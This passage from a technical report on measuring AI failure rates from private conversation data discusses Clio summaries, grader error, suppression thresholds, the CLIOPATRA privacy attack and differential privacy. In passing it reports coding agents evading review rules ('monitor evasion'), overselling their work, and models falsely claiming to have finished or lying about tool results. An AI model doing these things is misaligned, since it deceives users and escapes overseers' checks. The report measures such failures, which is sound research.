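| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Using *SWE-chat* to predict Transluce's overselling rate would have given an answer wrong by a factor of about 18. That factor is uncertain, because 0.1% of Transluce's sessions is only about four cases. The two groups also used different models for different tasks, and many sessions have no review process for an agent to evade. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user, whose projects had explicit review rules. Without that user's cases, the *SWE-chat* rate would be about 1%.

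GitHub is unusually well placed to compare failure rates in public and private sessions, because it hosts the public Copilot sessions in *AgentLogs* and the same agent also works in private repositories. If customers agreed to let an automated grader count failures in their private repositories, GitHub could publish the ratio between the two rates without releasing any private code.

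## Aggregate summaries written by AI

Since 2024, Anthropic has published counts and descriptions of private Claude conversations without publishing the conversations themselves. It uses a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, though researchers mostly use the old name. An AI model answers questions about each conversation, software groups similar answers, and analysts see an aggregate summary with a description and a count for each group.

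An evaluator could use the counts to estimate how much traffic falls into each stratum, which reweighting requires, or how many conversations contain a given failure. Clio is much better at the first. A model can usually tell what a conversation is about, but when it looks for something rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

### From conversation to summary

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

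1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the user wants or how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. For open-ended questions, its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. The software tallies multiple-choice answers. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups answers with similar numbers.
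3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model names and describes each remaining group. It sees a sample of 50 answers from the group and 50 similar answers from outside it, so that the description captures what sets the group apart.
5. A model rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.

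Clio can also arrange the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. In 2024 a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so analyzing millions of conversations is affordable.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each step. About 10% of raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the model's answers. The model used to rate the final descriptions flagged none of them.

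The published Clio results cover consumer chats and leave out business customers. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excluded certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), and didn't publish those results.

### How well Clio sorts topics

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It was 84% across 18 categories on a second synthetic set about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers suspect that some of these conversations were poorly written, because Claude did not readily write about such subjects, and that some categories overlapped.

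People also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main error was in long conversations on several topics, where summaries left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful ones. This could distort estimates of each topic's share of traffic. If someone spends an hour on a spreadsheet and briefly mentions feeling hopeless, Clio might count the whole conversation as a personal crisis. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, and each conversation goes into only one group per open-ended question.

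### Finding errors in safety classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers flag conversations that may break its usage policy. To look for classifier mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to group 500,000 conversations and had Claude score how concerning each one was. They then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were useful for finding possible mistakes.

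Groups with low scores but many flags pointed to false alarms. The classifiers had flagged advice on job applications, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. They had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless programming questions related to security. Groups with high scores but few flags pointed to missed violations, such as translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

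Many of the role-play conversations behind the 69% figure may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that the classifiers missed 69% of the violations in that group. The concern score is also only another model's rating. When people ranked 200 conversations by how concerning they were, their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. That is good enough to show engineers where to look, and some engineers can then check.

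Anthropic's separate version of Clio for safety work has no minimum group size. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, its results can be traced to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff may see them. Members of the safety team can open flagged conversations to check whether a suspicious group really breaks the rules. In the research version, Anthropic's employees cannot access the conversations.

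### Shares of traffic

Reweighting can tolerate fairly large errors in Clio's counts. In the earlier example with four strata, personal crisis made up 1% of turns and the corrected failure rate was 0.16%. Suppose Clio reports a crisis share of 3%, with the extra two points taken from everyday chat. The corrected rate becomes

0.68 × 0.04% + 0.20 × 0.20% + 0.09 × 0.80% + 0.03 × 2.00% ≈ 0.20%

Tripling the crisis share raises the overall rate by only a quarter, but the model can easily make this error by misclassifying only about 2% of the other turns as crises. Small strata therefore need the most careful checking, especially if their failure rates are high.

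Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a lower crisis share than either figure in real conversations. They used Clio to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025, and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent safety concern, in about one in 300 (0.33%). If a developer used that share in the example and added the difference to everyday chat, the corrected rate would be about 0.15%. Raising the crisis share ninefold, to 3%, would raise the corrected rate only to 0.20%.

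Clio usually reports shares of conversations, while the example needs shares of turns. Figures from a 2026 pilot show that the two can differ greatly. In the pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technologies, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

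The Stanford team classified conversations by how much harm a mistake could do. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, report that 12% of the conversations they could classify were high-stakes, such as legal contracts or major financial decisions. These averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. If the remaining 88% averaged eight turns, high-stakes work would make up

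(0.12 × 12.4) / (0.12 × 12.4 + 0.88 × 8) ≈ 17%

of turns. A developer can make this conversion without reading anything, because software can count the turns in each group.

Traffic shares also go out of date, but a developer can keep measuring them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) describes a system that samples conversations every day and shows daily and hourly patterns. A developer with such a system would still have each season's traffic shares after deleting the chats.

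Anthropic drew the pilot's conversations from consumers on Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the shares don't measure how much of a bank's traffic is high-stakes. For METR's study of the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic drew sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the Stanford and Oxford samples, which came from Claude.ai. Its privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated, anonymised use, so summaries may cover people who have refused to let it train on their chats, and a cautious developer wouldn't replay those chats.

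### Counting failures with a grader that nobody can check

Sharma and colleagues also used Clio to look for model failures, including conversations in which Claude could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or fabricating information. They classed 76 in every 100,000 conversations as severe cases of this kind. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got more approval than average, so user ratings would have been a poor way to find the problem.

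We can't tell how many of the 76 severe cases were real. A screening model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in a test it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a comparison, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings. But that measure counts a moderate case labelled severe as agreement. Suppose the true rates were 56 severe and 400 moderate cases per 100,000, and the model labelled 5% of the moderate ones severe. It would report 76 severe cases, more than a quarter of them wrongly.

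The researchers give a narrow margin of error for a related figure. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval covers only the chance involved in sampling conversations. It would be just as narrow if half the cases were false alarms. (The researchers expect the true figure to be higher, since people don't always return to the chat to report what they did.)

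Anthropic has identified two habits that make Claude find too many problems. One is that it answers any question, even if the conversation offers no evidence. For example, if asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, and ordinary conversations will end up in groups labeled as problems. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

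The second habit is to assume the worst. Clio's designers instructed it to slightly prefer group names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because they wanted to avoid missing real harms. Claude also tends to use strong language, and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's label often fits its worst conversations better than its typical ones.

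Even a small false-alarm rate can swamp a rare failure. If p is the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader detects, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per 100,000 conversations, and the grader detects 90% of failures but wrongly flags 10 good conversations in every 100,000. The reported rate would be 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate. This grader would look excellent in most tests because it classifies about 99.99% of good conversations correctly.

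An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.9. If the false-alarm rate is unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is a mistake, to 14.5 / 0.9 ≈ 16 per 100,000, if none are.

A person could narrow this range by reading a random sample of 100 flagged conversations. About 31% of flagged conversations contain real failures, so the sample would put the true rate between about 3.5 and 6.5 per 100,000, allowing for sampling error. The reading would take perhaps a day, but Clio's research version doesn't allow it.

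An evaluator without access to the conversations can test the grader on other transcripts. METR, for example, asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken people without AI. METR knew the true times for tasks from an earlier study, and Claude's estimates correlated with them. An evaluator can also run the grader on transcripts with known failures to measure what share it detects. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 good conversations with no false alarms, and those conversations would have to resemble the private ones.

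Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks of trial runs. The outside groups in the pilot couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed its own privacy review. Instead they tried their questions on WildChat, the public dataset, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use than WildChat. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had led to misleading descriptions. A question that produced sensible descriptions but doubled the count would be much harder to notice than one that produced strange descriptions.

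The Stanford team compared Claude's answers with human ones on ten WildChat conversations per question. Agreement was 56% at first, and the team reworded the questions until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations. Even ten correct answers on new conversations, which would be stronger evidence, would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, because a grader with that error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

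This precision is enough for studying broad patterns, as the Stanford team wanted to do, but not for measuring failure rates. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. They traced 8.3% of these cases to hallucination, in which the model makes things up, which works out to 4.1% of all conversations. That figure can't be used as Claude's hallucination rate because it leaves out hallucinations that caused no visible trouble. The 8.3% may also miss some of the 42% of friction cases in which a vague request and a misunderstanding by the model made each other worse.

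Anthropic advises against using the descriptions to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and the accuracy tests in the original paper covered topics, not Claude's judgements of its own behaviour or of users' emotions. For counting, Anthropic recommends fixed multiple-choice questions, which keep the groups the same between runs but don't prevent false alarms.

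Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. Suppose the true rate in the worked example doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000 with a new model. The reported rate rises by only 31%, from 14.5 to 19. But subtracting the old reported rate from the new one and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct increase of 5 per 100,000, as long as the false-alarm rate stays the same. That rate may change, because the grader might react differently to the new model's style.

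### Failures in small groups

Clio's minimum group size is a suppression threshold, the number of users or conversations below which it doesn't report a category. Suppose the threshold is 50 conversations, the number that Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, use in their study of Clio's privacy. In a sample of 250,000, it hides any failure that occurs in fewer than

50 / 250,000 = 20 per 100,000

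conversations. Of the 20 kinds of failure that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.4, at least eight were rarer than that per turn, including violent content, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm.

The threshold also applies when Clio combines two answers, such as the topic and whether the model failed, so failures within a stratum are harder to see. The table applies the four strata and failure rates from the earlier example to a sample of 250,000 conversations, treating the example's shares and rates as per-conversation figures.

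| Stratum | Conversations in sample | Lowest failure rate that Clio would report | Failure rate in the example | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 175,000 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 70 |
| Professional advice | 50,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 100 |
| Agentic coding | 22,500 | 0.22% | 0.80% | 180 |
| Personal crisis | 2,500 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 50 |

Even with a perfect grader, Clio would report the crisis failures only about half the time. If a better model failed in 1.5% of crisis conversations, Clio would almost always report no failures, just as it would if the model never failed.

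Suppression also biases the reported numbers. A sample expected to contain 40 failures will contain at least 50 about 7% of the time. Clio would report the failure only in those cases, when the measured rate would be at least 25% too high. A researcher who collected results from many studies and ignored the suppressed ones would overestimate how common rare failures are.

A reader can sometimes work out a hidden number by subtraction, as with the sixth engineer's salary. For a yes-or-no question about a failure, subtracting the "no" answers from the sample size would reveal a suppressed "yes" count. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. Subtraction doesn't work for open-ended questions. Anthropic also merges some small groups with others, so a rare failure can end up in a group described as something else.

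To avoid helping people misuse Claude, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended group and redacted or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. In the Stanford data, this affected 1.9% of groups, containing 4.28% of conversations. Shao and colleagues excluded from all their statistics the conversations that Anthropic had removed for breaking its policies, which made up less than 5%. Harmful replies are more likely when someone has got around the safeguards, so the data probably leaves out many of the failures that a safety evaluator most wants to count. OpenAI's highest published rate for harmful content in GPT-5.4 was about 0.11% of turns, and failures at a similar rate could all fall within the 4.28% of conversations affected.

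Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. So if Clio finds no unsafe behaviour, that doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic's safety team can use its own version of Clio to look for smaller groups, but Claude's answers still contain errors, and outside researchers don't see those results.

### The privacy audit and the CLIOPATRA attack

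Before releasing the pilot data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credit, and a description of the harms the system is meant to prevent. Anthropic assumed an intruder would know how Clio works, have the most capable AI models, and be able to search anything public. It used the EU regulators' three draft tests for anonymous data as its standard.

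The specialists didn't identify anyone or find any other violation of that standard. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since the link revealed nothing about a particular person or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

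The audit tested what an attacker can learn from the published data. Annamalai and colleagues developed CLIOPATRA, an attack in which the attacker can also add conversations to the data before Clio analyses it. They ran it on their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's system, using 1,000 WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker tried to learn which of 47 diseases a particular user had. They assumed the attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and could see the published descriptions.

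The attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the medical chats in a copy of Clio that used Qwen, a family of open models. Its answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed the instructions, the attack answered for 17% of the chats and was right every time. An attacker who guessed whenever the attack gave no answer was right for 34%, or 39% with help from an AI model. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22%.

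Larger datasets protected users better. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack gave an answer for 26% of chats in a dataset of 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Its answers remained accurate, so a few people were still fully exposed. The attack also worked on text other than medical histories, extracting secret access keys from 56% of the invented requests for software in one test.

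Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 descriptions from which the attacker could correctly read the disease. Most worryingly, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half its best rating. The checking model treated ages, genders and diseases as common information and did not account for the fact that together they can identify someone. Like the graders that look for failures, the check did well on the errors its designers had in mind. Tamkin and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 98% on examples into which they had inserted private details such as names and addresses.

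Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. The company questioned how feasible it would be in practice, acknowledged the overall risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. In the document on the pilot, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but would take too much effort for the reward, because an attacker wouldn't know when the company would collect a sample or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, and human reviewers might notice the result.

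Random sampling protects any one person well because it will probably leave out their chat, whereas in CLIOPATRA's tests the victim's chat was always in the data. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, a particular chat would have about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being included in a sample of 250,000 from two weeks. An attacker seeking one person's medical history would almost certainly fail, but one willing to accept anyone's would have many more chances.

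The researchers reply that the pilot weakens Anthropic's argument, because outside researchers know the design of their study in advance and their acquaintances might too. The researchers also point to Anthropic's own reports of people abusing Claude with large numbers of automated accounts, and argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today. The privacy researcher who blogs as Ted calls CLIOPATRA a clever new version of an old attack. He had kept his doubts about Clio's approach to himself because nobody had demonstrated a real-world risk.

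The results of the audit and the attack are compatible. The pilot data is probably safe, since the specialists found nothing and there is no sign that anyone planted conversations in it. But Clio's protection depends on attackers finding the effort too great, and that could change as Anthropic gives more researchers access. Differentially private counts can limit what attackers learn no matter how much effort they make, though the counts are less accurate.

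### The cost of larger groups

Raising the minimum group size makes it harder to connect a description with a person, but it also hides more failures. Anthropic hasn't said how high it will set the minimum. If it rose from 50 to 500 conversations in a sample of 250,000, Clio would hide any failure rarer than 200 per 100,000. Only three of the GPT-5.4 failure rates quoted earlier were higher than that per turn: those for fabricating facts, falsely claiming to have finished and lying about tool results. In the personal-crisis stratum, the model would have to fail in a fifth of conversations before Clio reported the failure.

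A sample ten times as large would restore the old limit of 20 per 100,000. At 2024 prices, a run on 2.5 million conversations would cost about $1,200, a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size. CLIOPATRA's results suggest that each person in the larger dataset would also be harder to target. But a model would process ten times as many people's chats, and under the GDPR the developer would have to explain why it needed them all.

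## Differentially private counts

A developer can publish a small count without exposing anyone if it adds random noise first. In the earlier example, subtracting 40 from 41 exposed a single conversation about self-harm at one school. If the developer added noise of one or two to each count, it might publish 42 and 39, or 40 and 41, and the difference would reveal very little about that school. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on what such results can reveal about one person's data, no matter what else an attacker knows or how many conversations the attacker has planted.

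### What epsilon and delta mean

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one conversation. A randomised procedure M satisfies DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, any published result is almost as likely without a given conversation as with it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a grader flagged a particular conversation. If δ is zero, seeing the result can raise that probability to at most 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10. *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2025) notes that researchers recommend an ε of about 1 or less, but that organisations often use larger values to get more accurate results.

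The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of conversations, because otherwise a procedure that published one random conversation in full could qualify as differentially private. For 10 million conversations, 10⁻⁸ is a reasonable choice.

### Noise on a count

In the central version of DP, a trusted party such as the developer holds the real conversations and adds noise only to the results it releases. One conversation can change a count of failures by at most one. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|) at x. Changing the true count by one then multiplies or divides the probability density of any published value by at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

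The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. It is the same size for a log of 100,000 conversations as for one of 10 million, so the number of failures matters more than the number of conversations. If n is the number of conversations and p the true failure rate, the variance formula in Kao and Reiter gives

variance of the noisy count = np(1 − p) + 2/ε²

The first term is the chance variation in the number of failures, and the second is the noise. The table applies this to a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

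| ε | Standard deviation of noise | Standard error with 10 million conversations (100 failures expected) | Standard error with 100,000 conversations (1 failure expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 17.3 | 14.2 |

At an ε of 1, the noise barely changes a count of 100 failures but is larger than a count of one.

Small strata benefit most from adding noise to counts instead of suppressing them. Clio would often suppress the 50 failures expected in the personal-crisis stratum of the earlier sample. A DP count with an ε of 1 would always appear, and the noise would raise its standard error from 7.0 to 7.1. If a better model failed in 1.5% of crisis conversations, the count would fall to around 37 or 38.

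Counting failures separately in forty strata causes no more privacy loss than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to a single stratum. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) gives methods for computing a confidence interval for the overall rate that accounts for the noise in such counts.

Counting twenty kinds of failure requires more noise than counting one, because a conversation might contain several. The ε values of separate results about the same data add up, and the total that a developer allows is its privacy budget. If the total is 1, each of the twenty counts gets 0.05, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 28. Alternatively, the developer could let each conversation count towards at most two kinds of failure. The standard deviation would then be only 2.8, but the counts would miss any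 other kinds of failure in that conversation.

DP doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. The grader in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10 good conversations in every 100,000, which would produce 1,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Noise of 1.4 hardly matters by comparison. A developer that wants a more accurate rate should work on improving the grader before considering a larger ε.

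Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, work out the effect of noise on a comparison of two rates. Suppose the graders find X failures with the new model and Y with the old one, in equally large samples. For rare failures, the variance of the logarithm of X/Y is roughly

1/X + 1/Y + (2/ε²)(1/X² + 1/Y²)

With Laplace noise, this is only an approximation when the counts are small.

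If the old model failed 100 times and the new one 60, the new rate is 0.6 times the old. Without noise, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.44 to 0.83. It barely changes when ε is 1, but when ε is 0.1 it runs from 0.32 to 1.12, so the developer can no longer be confident that the new model is better. If the counts are only 10 and 6, the interval runs from 0.22 to 1.65 even without noise, which is too wide to show which model is better. Setting ε to 1 widens it to 0.19 to 1.89. Shoham and Ligett likewise conclude that noise hurts most where the data was already too sparse.

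### An upper bound when the noisy count is zero

By the rule of three, n conversations without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If the count is noisy, the published figure might be zero even though one or two failures occurred. The simplest way to allow for this is to split the 5% chance of error equally between the noise and the sampling.

For the noise, the chance that it lowers the count by t or more is ½e^(−εt). Setting this to 2.5% gives t = ln 20/ε, which is 2.996 when ε is 1. The true count is a whole number, so it is at most 2. For the sampling, we need the largest expected number of failures, λ, that would still produce two or fewer with a probability of 2.5%:

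e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025

The solution is λ ≈ 7.2, so the upper bound is 7.2/n. For 100,000 conversations, that is 7.2 failures per 100,000 instead of 3. For 10 million conversations, it is 0.072 per 100,000, which is low enough for most purposes.

This bound is looser than it needs to be, because it treats the noise and the sampling as separate risks. A true count of k produces a noisy count of zero or less with probability ½e^(−εk). Averaging this over the possible values of k gives

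Pr(noisy count ≤ 0) = ½ exp(−λ(1 − e^(−ε)))

Setting this to 5% gives λ = ln 10/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 3.6 when ε is 1. This is a one-sided version of the exact interval that Kao and Reiter propose. They slightly prefer a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rate. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, a noisy count of exactly zero gives λ ≈ 3/(1 − e^(−ε)), which approaches the ordinary rule of three as ε grows.

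| ε | Splitting the error | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2/n | 3.6/n | 4.7/n |
| 0.5 | 11.7/n | 5.9/n | 7.6/n |
| 0.1 | 42/n | 24/n | 31/n |

Kao and Reiter tested their intervals on true rates of 10% and above, so their simulations provide little evidence about failures that happen once in 100,000 conversations. The simulations do show why an evaluator shouldn't just put noisy numbers into a textbook formula. With 100 people, a true rate of 10% and an ε of 0.1, almost 90% of the intervals from that formula included impossible rates, such as negative ones. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2017) argues that methods for analysing noisy data should err towards claiming too little. That principle favours 7.2/n for a safety claim, unless the difference would change a decision.

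### Protecting a person who has many conversations

The guarantee so far covers one conversation. Someone with 50 flagged conversations could change the count by 50, and the guarantee for all 50 together weakens to an ε of 50, which is no real protection. To protect everything one user wrote, the noise has to grow with the largest number of conversations any user can add, as Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*. A few very heavy users can therefore make the count too noisy to use. The usual remedy is to cap each user's contribution.

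Suppose a million light users have five conversations each and 10,000 heavy users have 500 each, for a total of 10 million conversations. The model fails 100 times, 20 with light users and 80 with heavy users. The developer sets ε to 1 and randomly selects conversations from each user, up to the cap.

| Cap per user | Conversations counted | Failures expected | Failures per 100,000 | Standard deviation of noise, in failures |
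|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 4.2 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 21.6 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 million | 36 | 0.60 | 141 |
| 500 | 10 million | 100 | 1.00 | 707 |

None of these caps works well. Low caps discard most of the heavy users' conversations, where most failures happen, so the estimated failure rate is less than half the true rate. High caps reduce this bias but require noise larger than the number of failures.

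It is better to cap failures than conversations. The grader can check all 10 million conversations, and the developer can let each user add at most two failures to the total. If the 80 failures among heavy users are spread over nearly 80 people, this cap loses almost none of them, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8. (The total number of conversations also needs noise, but an error of several hundred in 10 million is trivial.)

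That design stops working when a few people experience many of the failures, as with monitor evasion in the *SWE-chat* sessions. If one user had 40 of the 100 failures, a cap of two would reduce the expected count to 62, while a cap of 40 would raise the noise to 57. No DP method can avoid this tradeoff, because a count that reliably included all 40 would reveal that user's influence, which DP is supposed to hide. The developer can instead report the share of users who experienced at least one failure. One person can change the number of affected users by at most one, so the noise is 1.4 again, but the result doesn't show how often each affected user had the problem.

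Liu, Suresh and colleagues also show how to choose a cap. Lowering the cap by one removes one failure from the count for each user above it, and reduces the average size of the noise by 1/ε. For a single count, a good cap therefore leaves about 1/ε users above it. If ε is 0.1, the cap should be near the tenth-highest failure count among users, and the resulting error is at most twice the smallest that any cap could achieve. Looking up that failure count also reveals something about the users, so the developer has to estimate it with noise, which uses part of the privacy budget.

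*Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, recalculates the cap this way every day. A changing cap would be risky for failure rates, because if it fell from five to two during a month, the reported rate could fall even though the model was failing just as often.

Some methods for estimating averages are unsuitable for rare failures. In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) limit users' contributions in the way that minimises the error on the worst possible dataset. Their method keeps all of a heavy user's values but squeezes them towards the middle of the range. Suppose the heaviest user has 1,000 conversations and the next heaviest has 500. With an ε of 1, the method would record each of the first user's good conversations as a quarter of a failure, adding about 250 failures that never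 happened. This error might be acceptable when the failure rate is near 50%, but not when it is near zero.

For business traffic, a privacy guarantee could cover the business or only its individual customers. Suppose a bank's customer service tool accounts for 2 million of the 10 million conversations. Hiding any one customer's influence on the total is feasible, but hiding the bank's would require enormous noise or a drastic cap on its contribution. A contract that promises to keep the bank's usage confidential could therefore be much harder to satisfy than one that protects the people who wrote the messages.

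### When each device adds its own noise

The methods above require someone to see the true answers, even if only inside secure hardware. In the local version of DP, each user's device checks that user's conversations and randomises the answer before sending it. At an ε of 1, the device reports the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise.

Suppose 10 million users each send one answer, and 100 of them experienced a failure. About 2.7 million devices will falsely report one. The 100 real failures raise the expected number of reports by only 46, while chance alone makes the number vary by about 1,400. After correcting for the false answers, the estimated number of failures has a standard deviation of

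√n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1) ≈ 3,000

so 100 failures are invisible. A failure would have to affect about 6,000 of the 10 million users to stand two standard deviations above zero. Adding users helps slowly, because the noise grows with the square root of their number. To detect a failure that affects one user in 100,000, the developer would need about 37 billion users.

Raising ε would reduce the noise, but getting it down to 10 requires an ε of about 11.5. At that level, only about one answer in 100,000 is false, so this setting protects almost nobody.

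The local version is far better at measuring traffic shares than rare failures. If 1% of 10 million users have a conversation in the personal-crisis stratum, the estimate would be 100,000 people with a standard deviation of about 3,000, a relative error of 3%. Customers that won't send any text to the developer could therefore still help it reweight a test, though they couldn't usefully report rare failures this way.

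### Failures that nobody has listed

A developer that lists twenty failures in advance can publish a noisy count for each, including those that never happened. It can't do this for labels that a model invents while reading the conversations. If such a label appears, at least one conversation must have produced it, and the label may name a person or a product.

DP methods therefore release a new label only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the threshold

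τ = ⌈(1/ε) ln((e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1)δ))⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁸, τ is 18, so the noisy count must be at least 19. The method also limits the noise to between −18 and 18. A label that comes from one user passes only if the noise takes its maximum value, which has a chance of less than 10⁻⁸. A label from 19 users passes 73% of the time, and one from 37 or more always passes.

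This calculation allows each user only one label. If each user can contribute five, the noisy count must reach 90.

Differential privacy is better at counting known failures than at revealing new ones. A failure that affected five users would have a published count of five, give or take 1.4, if it was already on the list, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing if it wasn't. Even a common new failure could stay hidden if the model described it differently each time, since forty labels with one user each would all fall below the threshold. A developer can partly get around this by looking for new failures in the chats of users who allow it, then adding them to the list used to count failures in everyone else's chats.

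### Repeated releases

If a developer publishes failure counts every week and protects users, the ε values add up, because many people use a chatbot every week. At an ε of 1 per week, the total after a year is 52. The values don't add up if the developer protects single conversations and counts each one only in the week it took place.

To keep the year's total ε at 1, the developer could give each week an ε of 1/52. If each user can add at most one failure a week, the noise on each weekly count would then have a standard deviation of about 74. Gaussian noise suits repeated releases better and, with a δ of 10⁻⁸, would reduce the standard deviation to about 44. Either amount of noise would hide a weekly count of 20 failures. If the developer published only an annual count of affected users, the standard deviation would be 1.4. Publishing more often therefore makes it easier to notice a sudden,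 large problem but harder to measure a small, steady one.

Publishing another count from the same conversations also uses up some of the budget. If a coding agent's false claims about tests were discovered in October, as in the earlier example, the developer could check any conversations it still had from September. But if it had already used the whole budget on its original list of failures, it couldn't publish the new count without weakening its privacy promise. To be able to publish such counts, it would have to reserve part of the budget for failures nobody has thought of yet and accept more noise in the counts it publishes in the meantime.

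### Urania and its successors

Google's Urania applies DP to the kind of summary that Clio produces. Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe four steps:

1. As in Clio, a language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into numbers.
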